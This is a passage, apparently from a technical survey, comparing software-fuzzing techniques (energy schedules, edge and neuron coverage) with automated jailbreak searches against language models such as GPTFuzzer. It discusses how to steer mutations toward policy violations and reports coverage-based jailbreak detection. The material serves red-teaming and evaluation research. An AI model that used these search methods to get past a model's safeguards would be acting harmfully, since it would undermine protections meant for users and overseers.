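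where *pᵢ* is the share of mutants that show behaviour *i*. If 97 of a seed's 100 mutants behave in one way and the other three in three different ways, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If the mutants divide evenly among four behaviours, it is 2 bits. The second seed's next mutant is much harder to predict, so the fuzzer learns more from running it. Entropic concentrates on behaviours that are rare across the whole session, so that a seed gets no credit for spreading its mutants over things the fuzzer has seen thousands of times.

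Entropic is part of LibFuzzer, where a seed's energy determines its chance of selection but not the length of its turn. Böhme, Manès and Cha tested Entropic on more than 250 open-source programs. In *Entropic*, a note that accompanied the code, they report that it reached the same coverage in less than half the time on most test programs. By 2020 it was running on more than 25,000 machines.

*EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats assigning energy as an adversarial bandit problem, in which the reward rate of each option can change in any way, rather than staying fixed as in an ordinary bandit problem. This suits fuzzing better because a seed becomes less useful as the fuzzer exhausts the paths around it. EcoFuzz estimates each seed's chance of producing a new path and tries to avoid giving too much energy to common paths, as AFL does. In the Alphuzz experiments, however, it found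 fewer bugs than AFL.

*MobFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a bandit algorithm to choose, at regular intervals, which combination of objectives to pursue, such as speed, memory use or satisfied comparisons. While some seeds are still untried, each gets a small amount of energy, equal to the average number of runs that one unit of progress has taken so far. Later, seeds that score well on the chosen objectives get more. The paper reports up to 55% less energy spent and up to 6% more coverage than other fuzzers.

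AFLGo is for testers who already know which part of a program they want to reach, for instance a recently patched function. Ralli and Coppa (2026), in *BullsEye*, set out its method. AFLGo first calculates how far each block of code is from the target. A seed's distance *D* is the average over the blocks it runs, rescaled so that the closest seed in the pool has 0 and the farthest has 1. AFLGo then multiplies AFL's usual energy by

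2^(10(*q* − 0.5)), where *q* = (1 − *D*)(1 − *T*) + 0.5*T*

*T* is a "temperature" that starts at 1 and falls over time, as in simulated annealing. It is unrelated to a language model's sampling temperature. The tester sets a time *t*ₓ at which the fuzzer should mostly stop exploring, and *T* = 20^(−*t*/*t*ₓ). At the start, the factor is 1 for every seed. A quarter of the way to *t*ₓ, the closest seed gets about 6 times its usual energy and the farthest about a sixth. At *t*ₓ, the factors are about 27 and 1/27, and they eventually approach 32 and 1/32.

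AFLGo uses one clock for the whole session. Ralli and Coppa object that a seed that first reaches an important branch late in the session gets no period of exploration. Their fuzzer, BullsEye, starts a separate clock for each such branch. It reproduced all 40 of the known device firmware flaws it was tested on, while the best of the four other fuzzers tested, one of which was a reimplementation of AFLGo, reproduced 35. BullsEye also measures distance differently and uses better mutations, so the separate clocks may account for little of its advantage.

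An attack search could use the annealing formula unchanged, but it would need a measure of each seed's distance from the target. AFLGo computes that distance from a map of the program's possible steps, and a language model has no such map between a refusal and a violation.

### One mutant per turn

Attack searches usually omit energy scheduling. PandaGuard's *panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer package* documents an implementation of GPTFuzzer in which energy is a setting that defaults to 1. At that default, the search picks a seed, makes one mutant, sends it to the target model and picks again, so seed selection alone determines how many mutants each seed receives.

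An energy of one often loses nothing. If a schedule would give a seed ten mutants in a row, a selection rule can pick the same seed ten times, or switch to another seed after the third. AFL has a practical reason to give seeds long turns, because each run is so short that reconsidering the whole pool after every one would slow the fuzzer down, but an attack search doesn't have this problem. An energy of one also resembles the low constant schedule that did best early on in Böhme and colleagues' comparison, although even the early part of their sessions was far longer than a typical attack search.

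Fixing the energy does lose something when the selection rule has less information than an energy schedule would have. AFLFast and Entropic learn from every run, including those that don't crash. GPTFuzzer's bandit learns only from successes, and without any it gives every seed an equal number of turns. Raising the energy to ten would not help, because every seed would get ten mutants per turn. The search needs feedback that distinguishes one refusal from another, which either selection or energy can then use.

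Sending queries in parallel can also raise a seed's energy unintentionally. Suppose a tester sends 20 prompts at once. The upper confidence bound rule has no new results until the responses return, so it picks the same seed 20 times unless the tester adjusts it, giving that seed an energy of 20. Rules that draw at random, such as Thompson sampling, spread the batch over several seeds. PandaGuard also offers EXP3, a randomized rule for adversarial bandits.

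Energy can also be a misleading measure of how much work a seed requires. When GPTFuzzer tries each template on 100 questions, an energy of one requires 100 queries. The tester could save more queries by ending hopeless tests early, as the later fuzzer TurboFuzzLLM does, than by adjusting the number of mutants. If one call to the mutating model can return several rewordings, generating them together may take less computation than requesting each separately.

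### Counting behaviours instead of paths

AFLFast's formula needs only a count of how often each kind of result has occurred, so it can be used with results other than code paths. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to network software such as web servers, where a bug may appear only after a particular series of messages. Its fuzzer, SGFuzz, records the sequence of states the server passes through, such as "receiving header" and "sending body". It counts how often inputs reach each point in these sequences and treats a point as rare if its count is below average.

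If half the points on a seed's route are rare, its energy rises by half. SGFuzz then multiplies the result by the number of the seed's mutants divided by the number that follow exactly the same route. If a quarter of them do, this factor is 4, and the seed gets six times its original energy. The limit is ten times the original. SGFuzz found known bugs of this type about twice as fast as LibFuzzer. It also used the states to decide which inputs to keep and which bytes to change, so the energy rule produced only part of the gain.

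For a language model, the states could be categories of response. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a search has sent 200 queries without a violation. A classifier has sorted the responses into four categories, and the search has kept at least one seed from each. With AFLFast's formula, *α*/*β* = 20 and a limit of 20 mutants, four of the seeds get these energies:

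| Seed | Category of its response | Responses in that category | Earlier turns | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat refusal | 170 | 3 | 0.9 |
| B | Refusal with a safe alternative | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Question about the user's purpose | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| D | General discussion of the topic | 2 | 0 | 10 |

A bandit that rewards only violations would also pick D next, because D has had no turns, but after one failure it would treat D like B and C. The formula instead uses information from 200 failures to give D more than half of the next 18 mutants.

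D's result may be misleading, though. If the classifier mislabels 1 in 100 flat refusals as general discussion, 170 refusals produce 1.7 such errors on average, which is nearly the whole count for D's category. Because the formula favours rare results, it also favours refusals mislabelled as rare results. The language model also samples its responses randomly, so D's prompt might get a flat refusal next time. Sending the prompt two or three more times before making ten mutants from it would check the result with few extra queries.

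Even a genuinely rare response may not be a step towards a violation. Böhme and colleagues favoured rare paths because valid files tend to take them and reach more of the program's code. A model's answer in the wrong language is also rare, but the prompt that caused it may be of no use to an attacker. Pham and colleagues' fuzzer for structured files avoids a similar problem by giving more energy to seeds that are closer to valid files. An attack search could likewise give less energy to mutants that have drifted from the original request.

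### When equal shares do better

Adaptive allocation can fail even when the feedback is accurate. Liu and Tong (2026), in *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing*, tested it on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer assets. They gave each contract its own fuzzing session and divided a shared budget among the sessions, aiming to get at least one report of the right type of flaw for as many contracts as possible.

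With an average of 100 runs per contract, fuzzing with equal shares found flaws in 53.2 of 143 contracts (averaged over eight repetitions). A planner who knew in advance how many runs each contract needed could have reached 73.8. Liu and Tong tried eight rules that adjusted the shares during the session, including two bandits. Over the whole range of budgets, all eight did worse than equal shares, by 1.7% to 44.2%. Seven also did worse on a second set of 350 contracts.

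The rules did respond to their feedback. At 100 runs per contract, the upper confidence bound rule increased code coverage by 14.4%, but it found flaws in only 52.9 contracts. Coverage was a poor guide to which session would soon report a flaw. Liu and Tong tested five such signals, which scored between 0.32 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sessions that were still discovering new behaviour tended to need more runs before their first report.

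Information from earlier sessions did help. Liu and Tong trained a model on past results to estimate from a contract's code how likely the contract was to produce a report after a given number of runs. Allocation based on these estimates beat equal shares by 5.4% and 4.8% on the two sets, averaged over a range of budgets. They tested this with new random seeds but the same contracts. Although they excluded each contract's own results from its prediction, the gain could be smaller on an entirely new collection.

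A tester who needs one violation for each harmful request on a list is in much the same position. Each request corresponds to a contract, and the tester has to decide how many queries to use on it. A schedule that rewards new kinds of refusal might well find more kinds of refusal without finding more violations. Liu and Tong's results are less informative about how to divide mutants among seeds for the same request, because Liu and Tong didn't change how each session selects its seeds.

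Adaptive allocation worked better in *CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which runs six fuzzers on the same program and decides which one gets the next turn. It found 34.2 distinct bugs, summed over nine programs, while three earlier schedulers found between 28.4 and 29.0. Picking the best single fuzzer for each program with hindsight would have found 32.0. CAROL uses 15 signals, such as how long a fuzzer has waited and whether it has stopped making progress. The gain disappeared without these signals.

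Past rewards alone were nearly useless for ranking the fuzzers. Liu, Xu and colleagues divided each session into twelve periods and found that the rankings from neighbouring periods had a correlation of only 0.059. The correlation between rankings from two random halves of the same period was no higher, at 0.057, so the rankings were mostly noise even within a single period. An attack search with a few hundred queries has far less data for ranking its seeds.

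### Using results from earlier models

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a language model's attempts among mathematics, coding and proof problems. The model tries a problem repeatedly, a checker tests whether each answer is right, and solved problems leave the pool. The baseline is round-robin, which gives every unsolved problem one attempt in turn.

Without prior information about individual problems, none of three adaptive policies beat round-robin by more than 0.3 percentage points. Bae explains that if the problems look alike at the start and the attempts are independent, the only evidence about an unsolved problem is how many attempts on it have failed. The problem with the fewest failures has the best chance of being solved, so the best policy is to try it next, which is what round-robin does.

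Results improved when Bae used a related model's success rate on each problem as a starting estimate. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to about 27% with Thompson sampling. The choice among the three policies mattered much less than the quality of the estimates. The gain from Thompson sampling disappeared when the rank correlation between the estimates and the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Asking a strong language model to judge each problem's difficulty from its text added at most 1.7 percentage points on the hardest set.

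The obvious source of such estimates for an attack search is a test of the model's previous version. GPTFuzzer's searches were much shorter when they started from the templates that had worked best on Llama 2, but those templates came from tests on the same model, not an earlier version. Developers train new versions to resist known jailbreaks, so the templates that worked best before may be the ones that no longer work. Bae recommends measuring the correlation on a small sample first and returning to round-robin if it is low. Mixing the old estimates with a neutral one also limits the harm from wrong estimates. On an easy set of problems, one policy lost 10.9 points by relying entirely on imperfect estimates.

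The judge may be a bigger obstacle. Bae found that the gain persisted when the checker wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but fell by about 40% when it wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers and almost vanished at 5%. A false acceptance removes an unsolved problem from the pool. At 5%, a problem that the model can never solve has a 56% chance of leaving the pool within 16 attempts. The model's average success rate on these sets was between 1% and 9%, and a well-defended model may violate its policy even less often. If so, a judge that wrongly reports a violation in 2% of refusals would produce more false successes than real ones, and an adaptive search would gain little until the tester found a better judge.

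Bae's argument for round-robin depends on attempts being independent, and in a fuzzer they are not. A mutant that joins the pool can make the next success more likely, as "bo" did in the toy program. Equal shares are a sensible default for dividing queries among harmful requests, at least when there are no good records from earlier tests. Within the search for a single request, unequal energy can still help, provided the search can identify mutants that make later success more likely.

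## What coverage does for a software fuzzer, and what a substitute would have to do

A software fuzzer uses coverage to identify useful mutants and to choose which seeds to mutate more. The tester also uses it to judge how thorough the session was. A signal that can do one of these jobs for a language model may be unable to do the other two.

### Three jobs

For admission, the fuzzer only needs to know whether a mutant's run added anything to the record. Steering takes more detail, because the fuzzer has to compare seeds. AFL favours small, fast seeds for each edge, AFLFast counts how many mutants have taken each path, and K-Scheduler estimates how much unvisited code lies near each seed.

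A tester relies on coverage most when the fuzzer finds no bugs, because coverage at least shows how much of the code ran. As Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) point out in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, a fuzzer that doesn't work at all would also find no bugs. They ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours at a time on 24 programs chosen for their history of many bugs, and on seven of the programs no fuzzer found a bug.

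A tester who gets 500 refusals from a language model likewise can't tell from the refusals alone whether the model is robust or the search sent 500 rewordings of one bad idea. Software testers can also compare the branches they have reached with the total number in the program, but a language model's behaviour has no such total unless the tester lists categories in advance.

Coverage also helps the tester sort failures. AFL counts a crash as unique if its run includes an edge that no earlier crash had, or lacks an edge that all earlier crashes shared. Sorting is essential because one flaw can cause thousands of crashes. Böhme and colleagues sorted 341,595 crash reports by type and location, then by hand, and found 235 distinct bugs. Likewise, a hundred successful jailbreaks may all use the same trick with different wording.

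### AFL's edge map

AFL stores its coverage in an array of 65,536 one-byte counters. During compilation, it gives each block of code a random number. Whenever the program moves from one block to the next, AFL halves the previous block's number, XORs the result with the current block's number (a bit-by-bit comparison), and adds one to the counter at the position this gives.

If block A is number 12 and block B is number 10, the step from A to B adds one to counter 12, and the step from B to A adds one to counter 9. Without the halving, both steps would add one to counter 6, and AFL would record them as the same step.

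After each run, AFL sorts each edge's count into one of eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A mutant joins the pool if it puts any edge's count in a bucket new to that edge. Each edge can therefore add at most eight mutants to the pool. With exact counts the limit would be 255, and a single loop could fill the pool with seeds that differ only in how many times they repeat it.

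AFL also keeps the pool small by recording individual edges instead of whole paths. A program with 20 independent two-way branches has 40 branch outcomes but about a million possible paths. If AFL kept every input that took a new path, it would keep almost every mutant it ran on such a program.

Even with buckets, only 10 to 30% of the seeds in the pool reached a new edge, according to AFL++'s technical notes. The rest joined because a count moved to a new bucket. *Registered Report* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues) tested whether these extra seeds are worth having by comparing AFL with a version that ignores the counts. On 25 programs with known bugs, the version without counts had the better average bug score, 88 to 74, but it was ahead on only five programs, while normal AFL was ahead on six. On another 22 programs, scored by coverage, normal AFL was slightly better. The value of the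 counts seems to depend heavily on the program.

The map can also miss new edges, because the block numbers are random and two edges can share a counter. If one of them has already run, AFL may not detect that a mutant has reached the other, and may discard the mutant. The AFL++ notes estimate that collisions affect 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000. *CollAFL* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported rates of up to 75%. It gave every known edge its own counter, and on 24 programs this change alone increased the number of security bugs found by 140% on average.

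AFL's developer accepted collisions because a small map fits in the processor's fast memory and the fuzzer can check it in microseconds. AFL found many bugs anyway, so a substitute for coverage doesn't have to be error-free. In an attack search, the equivalent of a collision would be a classifier putting two different kinds of refusal in the same category.

### How much detail to record

If a coverage measure misses what is new about an intermediate mutant, it breaks the chain of mutants that leads to a bug. *Be Sensitive and Collaborative* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) therefore compares coverage measures by their sensitivity. One measure is more sensitive than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates, and some additional pairs.

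One study added six more sensitive coverage measures to AFL and ran each on 205 small programs, most with a single planted flaw. AFL's own measure led to crashes in about 89 programs on average. Four of the new measures did better. One of the four also records which functions the program is currently inside, and the other three record the last few edges together. The remaining two, which also record the memory addresses the program uses, did worse than AFL's own measure.

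The pool sizes help explain why. On the compression tool gzip, the fuzzer kept 1,305 seeds with AFL's measure and 124,253 with the measure that records every memory access. Most of those 124,253 seeds differed only slightly, and the fuzzer had too little time to mutate them all.

Wang and colleagues also directly checked the chains of seeds that led to crashes. Across all runs, fuzzing with the measure that records functions crashed 13 programs that fuzzing with AFL's measure never crashed. In nine of these, AFL's measure would have discarded at least one seed in the chain. The difference on the other four may just be luck.

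No single measure was best everywhere. Fourteen fuzzers running in parallel, two for each of the seven measures, crashed 109 programs, while fourteen that all used AFL's measure crashed 94. An attack search could also combine several signals, but dividing a few hundred queries among the signals would leave very few for each.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

For each program and fuzzer in their experiment, Böhme and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the average coverage and the average number of bugs found over a session. The correlation averaged 0.91 on the 17 programs where any fuzzer found bugs, where 1 is a perfect match. But both totals can only go up during a session, so some of this correlation would appear even if coverage had nothing to do with finding bugs.

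The fuzzer with the most coverage does not necessarily find the most bugs. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on typically 10 to 20% of the programs.

This result may mean that coverage is a mediocre guide to finding bugs, or that the bug rankings are themselves unreliable. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose the second explanation in *In Bugs We Trust?*, a follow-up that Böhme co-wrote. They divided the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, repeating this for up to 10,000 splits. Their data came from the 2022 experiment, which used Google's FuzzBench platform, and from Magma, a collection of programs into which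 researchers have put 138 known bugs.

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one set of programs predicted its bug ranking on other programs better than its bug count on the first set did. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage and bug count predicted the ranking about equally well. Much of the disagreement in 2022 was therefore probably noise from counting rare events. Successful attacks on a well-defended language model are also rare, so a count of them may be just as noisy.

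These results compare whole fuzzers, and a faster fuzzer may both get more coverage and find more bugs, so they don't show that coverage can help locate the next bug. In Liu and Tong's tests on smart contracts, for example, extra coverage did not lead to more flaws.

Reaching faulty code is also not enough to expose the fault, because the program may have to be in a particular state when it gets there. In the 2022 experiment, the fuzzers reached most of their final coverage in the first 15 minutes but went on finding bugs for hours. Likewise, a tester can cover every category of harmful request with one prompt each without testing any of them thoroughly.

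Böhme and colleagues still recommend coverage as the goal for a fuzzer to pursue, because bugs are too rare to guide the search.

### Coverage and distance

A fuzzer that uses coverage keeps any input that reaches new code. A fuzzer can instead measure each input's distance from a chosen goal and prefer the closer ones, as AFLGo does when it aims for one part of a program. In the program that crashes on "bad!", the distance could be the number of characters still wrong.

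An attack search usually has a definite goal, so it could choose seeds by their distance from that goal. A judge could score each refusal from 1 to 10 by how much of the harmful request it answers, and the search could mutate the highest-scoring seed. But the search may get stuck if one line of mutants quickly reaches a score of 4 and never improves, because a line that starts at 1 and would eventually succeed is then never mutated again.

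Software tests give this worry some support. Fioraldi and colleagues compared normal AFL with a version that kept a mutant only if it raised a single score, based mainly on how much code the mutant ran. Normal AFL got an average bug score of 83, as did a version that used both rules, while the score-only version got 70.

The score-only version was nevertheless the best of the three on 4 of the 25 programs. On one of these, the PHP interpreter, it reached almost no new code. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs there were in code that the initial seeds already ran, so exploring further wasted time. The experiment is evidence against optimizing a single number, but not against using distance to a bug, because their score measured the amount of code.

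A search can get some of the benefits of both by dividing a distance into bands and keeping the first few mutants that reach each band. This works for admitting mutants and steering the search, but it is a poor measure of how thorough the search was. A tester who sees a best score of 4 after 500 queries can't tell whether the search tried fifty approaches or one.

### Five tests for a substitute

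**A substitute has to make few extra calls to the target model on each run.** Its calculations can be slower than a software fuzzer's. Sending each mutant 100 times would give a good estimate of its chance of success, but a budget of 500 queries would then be enough for only five mutants.

**It has to be discrete enough to saturate.** New readings should be common at first and become rare as the search runs out of new behaviour. Counting distinct output strings fails this test because sampling makes almost every long response new. The search would keep nearly every mutant, and its coverage would continue to rise even if it sent the same prompt repeatedly.

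The number of possible readings has to suit the query budget. Suppose a classifier checks each response for ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it offers an alternative. If the search records each feature separately, there are 20 possible readings. The first response produces ten of them, so at most ten later mutants can join the pool. If the search records combinations of features, there are 1,024 possible readings, and most responses in a 500-query session could count as new. If it records only whether the model refused, there are two possible readings, and no refusal after the first counts as new.

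**A substitute has to be stable under resampling and harmless rewording.** If the tester resends a prompt, or rewords it without affecting how the model handles the request, the measurement should usually stay the same. The opening words of a refusal are not stable under resampling, because the model may begin with an apology one time and not the next. The exact values of the model's activations on the prompt hardly change when the tester resends it, but adding a comma can change many of them.

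If 2% of responses are wrongly judged new, a 500-query session adds ten useless seeds to the pool. On a strong model, they could outnumber the seeds that bring the search closer to a successful attack.

**It has to mark partial progress.** A judge that reports only whether a response is a violation can't do this, so it would discard "bo" in the toy program. Edge coverage can also fail. If a program compares four characters in a single operation, no new edge appears until all four are right, so a fuzzer that relies on edges has to guess all four at once.

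Web servers provide a closer parallel to refusals. Under the HTTP/2 protocol, a browser has to send a request's header before its data. Ba and colleagues explain that a fuzzer can run the code for both in the wrong order and get the same edge coverage as it would from the right order. Only the right order puts the server in a state from which small mutations easily reach further code. The server's response codes don't reveal this state, so the fuzzer has to read it from variables inside the program. Two prompts that get identically worded refusals may differ in a similar way.

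**It has to be linked to real failures.** The topic of the response would meet most of the other requirements but not this one. A classifier can identify the topic with little compute, the list of topics is short, and the topic rarely changes between samples. But a mutant that changed the subject from the original request to gardening would count as a discovery, and the search could fill its pool with prompts that no longer contain a harmful request.

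A tester can check this link with the method Wang and colleagues used on chains of seeds. The tester traces each successful attack back through its ancestors and checks whether the signal would have kept every ancestor. This requires a log that includes the refused mutants, and some successes from a search that kept a few refused mutants as seeds. The tester also has to count the useless mutants the signal would have kept, because a signal that keeps every mutant would pass the ancestor check.

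## Neuron activations as coverage

The most direct substitute for edge coverage is a count of the neurons that the tests activate. Neurons are the small units in a network's layers that produce its activations. A tester who has the model's parameters can record which neurons activate, much as AFL records edges.

### DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure for networks that classify images, steer cars and detect malware. In most of these networks, a single random input ran all of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

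DeepXplore takes an image that several networks classify in the same way and changes it until one of them disagrees. Disagreement serves as the judge, because at least one of the networks must then be wrong. The tool follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect this quantity:

(the other networks' confidence in the original class) − λ₁ × (one network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

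The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a darker version of a road image made a driving system turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. DeepXplore's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. But the first two terms reward disagreement directly, so the errors are only weak evidence that the coverage term helps. Pei and colleagues warn that high neuron coverage alone may not cause many errors.

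One of their examples also reveals a gap in the measure. A network might mistake a clown for a car because it has rarely seen a nose and the colour red together. But an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, so two harmless images cover both neurons without testing the combination. AFL reduces the equivalent problem in software by counting pairs of blocks.

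Following a gradient is harder with text because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz instead uses a fuzzer's loop of mutating inputs and deciding which to keep. It treats a layer's activations as a vector and keeps an input if this vector is far enough from those of all earlier inputs. An approximate search for the nearest earlier vector keeps the check fast. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter, another fuzzer for neural networks, which picks seeds at random and is guided by neuron coverage.

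### The main criteria, with an example

Most neuron criteria divide the network into units and report the share of units that the tests have covered. The original one is:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold *t*. Lei Ma and colleagues then proposed a more detailed set of criteria called DeepGauge, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes as a generalisation of neuron coverage. Several of these criteria use each neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training data.

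- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections. It equals (sections that some test has hit) / (*k* × all neurons).
- **Boundary coverage** looks outside the range. It equals (neurons pushed below their minimum + neurons pushed above their maximum) / (2 × all neurons). A one-sided version, strong neuron activation coverage, equals (neurons pushed above their maximum) / (all neurons).
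- **Top-k coverage** equals (neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test) / (all neurons). A related criterion counts top-k patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons across the layers.

A later criterion, called NLC, uses covariance, which measures how two neurons' activations vary together across the tests:

covariance-based coverage = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|, summed over all layers

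where cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*) is the average of (*nᵢ* − mean of *nᵢ*) × (*nⱼ* − mean of *nⱼ*).

Take a single layer of four neurons, each with a training range from 0 to 1, and three prompts with these activations:

| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

If the tester runs them in order, the criteria give:

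| Criterion | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| k-multisection coverage, *k* = 2 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 |
| Boundary coverage | 0/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Top-k coverage, *k* = 1 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Top-k patterns, *k* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Vectors at least 1.0 apart (TensorFuzz) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
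| Covariance-based coverage | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

B counts as new under every criterion. C lies exactly halfway between A and B, and only k-multisection coverage would lead the tester to add it, because C is the first prompt to put neuron 4 in the upper half of its range. Adding C lowers covariance-based coverage, since an average prompt makes the set less spread out. A variant called NLC+ ignores prompts that lower the score, but its result then depends on the order of the tests.

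Researchers soon questioned whether neuron coverage criteria help to find errors. According to *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), a 2020 paper by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal for generating tests. Other critics found that some criteria correlated little with the quality of the network. Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the criteria would work on language models.

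### Which token to measure

A language model computes each neuron's activation separately for every token, so each neuron has many values for one prompt. A tester could average these values or use the value at a single token. *LeCov* (2024) instead tracks the neurons while the model generates its response. Its "instant" criteria count a neuron as covered if it is active, or among the top *k* in its layer, at any step. Its "frequent" criterion requires the neuron to be active more than *r* times. *LeCov* argues that the older criteria are inadequate for language models because they ignore changes over time.

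Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found little benefit in measuring coverage during the response. They measured it at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request, and at each of the next ten tokens. On the three larger of their four models, the difference in coverage between jailbreaks and harmless paraphrases was clearest at the last prompt token and shrank as the model generated more tokens.

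They also left out k-multisection and boundary coverage, because finding each neuron's range would mean running the model on all its training data. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. A tester could estimate the ranges from a smaller sample, but the boundaries would then depend on the sample.

### Jailbreaks compared with ordinary questions

Zhou and colleagues began with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 prompts of another kind. These are the average increases over the four models, measured in the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it:

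| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Covariance-based coverage | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Neuron coverage did well on this test, rising about five times as much for jailbreaks as for paraphrases. The gain from covariance was larger but varied widely between models, from 5% on Llama 2 to 109% on the smallest model.

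The rise may have more to do with the style of the jailbreaks than with safety. Adding 500 plainly worded harmful requests increased neuron coverage by only about 6%. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, so a jailbreak had no trained refusal to overcome, yet Pythia-12B had the largest increase, at 24%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' unusual templates and instructions may be part of the reason.

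Zhou and colleagues then trained a small neural network to detect jailbreaks. Each block of a language model consists of an attention layer and the layer that follows it, and the detector's input was the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer. OPT-125M has 12 blocks, so the detector received 12 numbers per prompt. They trained it on 2,500 ordinary questions and 2,500 jailbreaks, then tested it on six sets of prompts, including three kinds of attack that it had not seen in training. Average accuracy was 95.23% on OPT-125M, 93.92% on Llama 2 and 91.69% on Pythia, or 93.61% across the three models.

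Some results were weaker than those averages. On Pythia, the detector caught only 77% of attacks that append a string of optimised characters to the request, and it wrongly flagged 18% of a benchmark of ordinary factual questions.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would do little to guide a search. It separates jailbreak attempts from ordinary questions, but nearly every mutant in an attack search is a jailbreak attempt. If the search sends 500 mutants and the detector correctly labels all 500 as attacks, those labels give no basis for choosing which to mutate next. The detector's training labels were also based on the type of prompt, not the target model's response, so it was not trained to distinguish an attack that nearly worked from one that had no effect.

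The detector also differs from coverage in needing labelled examples, from which it learned which activation counts are typical of attacks. It classifies each prompt on its own, whereas coverage compares each prompt with all the earlier ones in the search.

Zhou and colleagues ran a small search experiment that started with five jailbreak prompts for Llama 2. In each round, GPT-4 wrote ten new versions of each prompt, and the version that raised coverage most became that prompt's next seed. A second search picked the next seed at random. After five rounds and 250 new prompts each, the guided search had 32 successes and the random one had 12.

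Part of this large difference probably has nothing to do with coverage. The guided search already led by 6 successes to 2 in the first round, when both searches were still rewriting the original five prompts and coverage had not yet affected which prompts were chosen. The published counts appear to be running totals. If so, the later rounds added 26 successes to the guided search and 10 to the random one. That is still promising, though one model and five initial prompts are a narrow basis for a conclusion. The experiment also didn't compare coverage with a judge's score, which a tester could use without access to the model's parameters.

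### Fuzzing for ordinary errors

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on a larger scale, using language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models did ordinary tasks such as sorting news articles, recognising sentiment, translating and summarising. On the classification tasks, an error was a wrong label caused by a small change to the text, such as one altered letter in "medicine". None of the tests involved refusals or safety policies.

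They first tested whether changes that cause errors raise coverage more than changes that don't. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that changed the model's answer and one that didn't. Adding the copies that left the answer unchanged raised coverage almost as much as adding the others. The difference was 0.32% according to the abstract and 0.28% according to the results section.

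The increases in their table suggest an even smaller difference, 0.23 percentage points per combination of criterion and model type. Over the 33 combinations, they add up to 1.596 for the errors and 1.520 for the harmless changes, whereas the paper's text gives totals of 2.849 and 2.757. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that almost all of the extra coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused errors.

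Neuron coverage with a high threshold was a partial exception. When *t* was 0.75, it rose by 0.041 for errors and 0.019 for harmless changes on models that only generate text, the type that chatbots use.

Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a fuzzer on the classification tasks. The fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 mutants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Like AFL, it added to its pool the mutants that raised coverage. The baseline mutated texts at random, without using coverage.

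| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 mutants | Running time | Errors per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 16.5 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s | 15.8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s | 11.5 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 7.7 |

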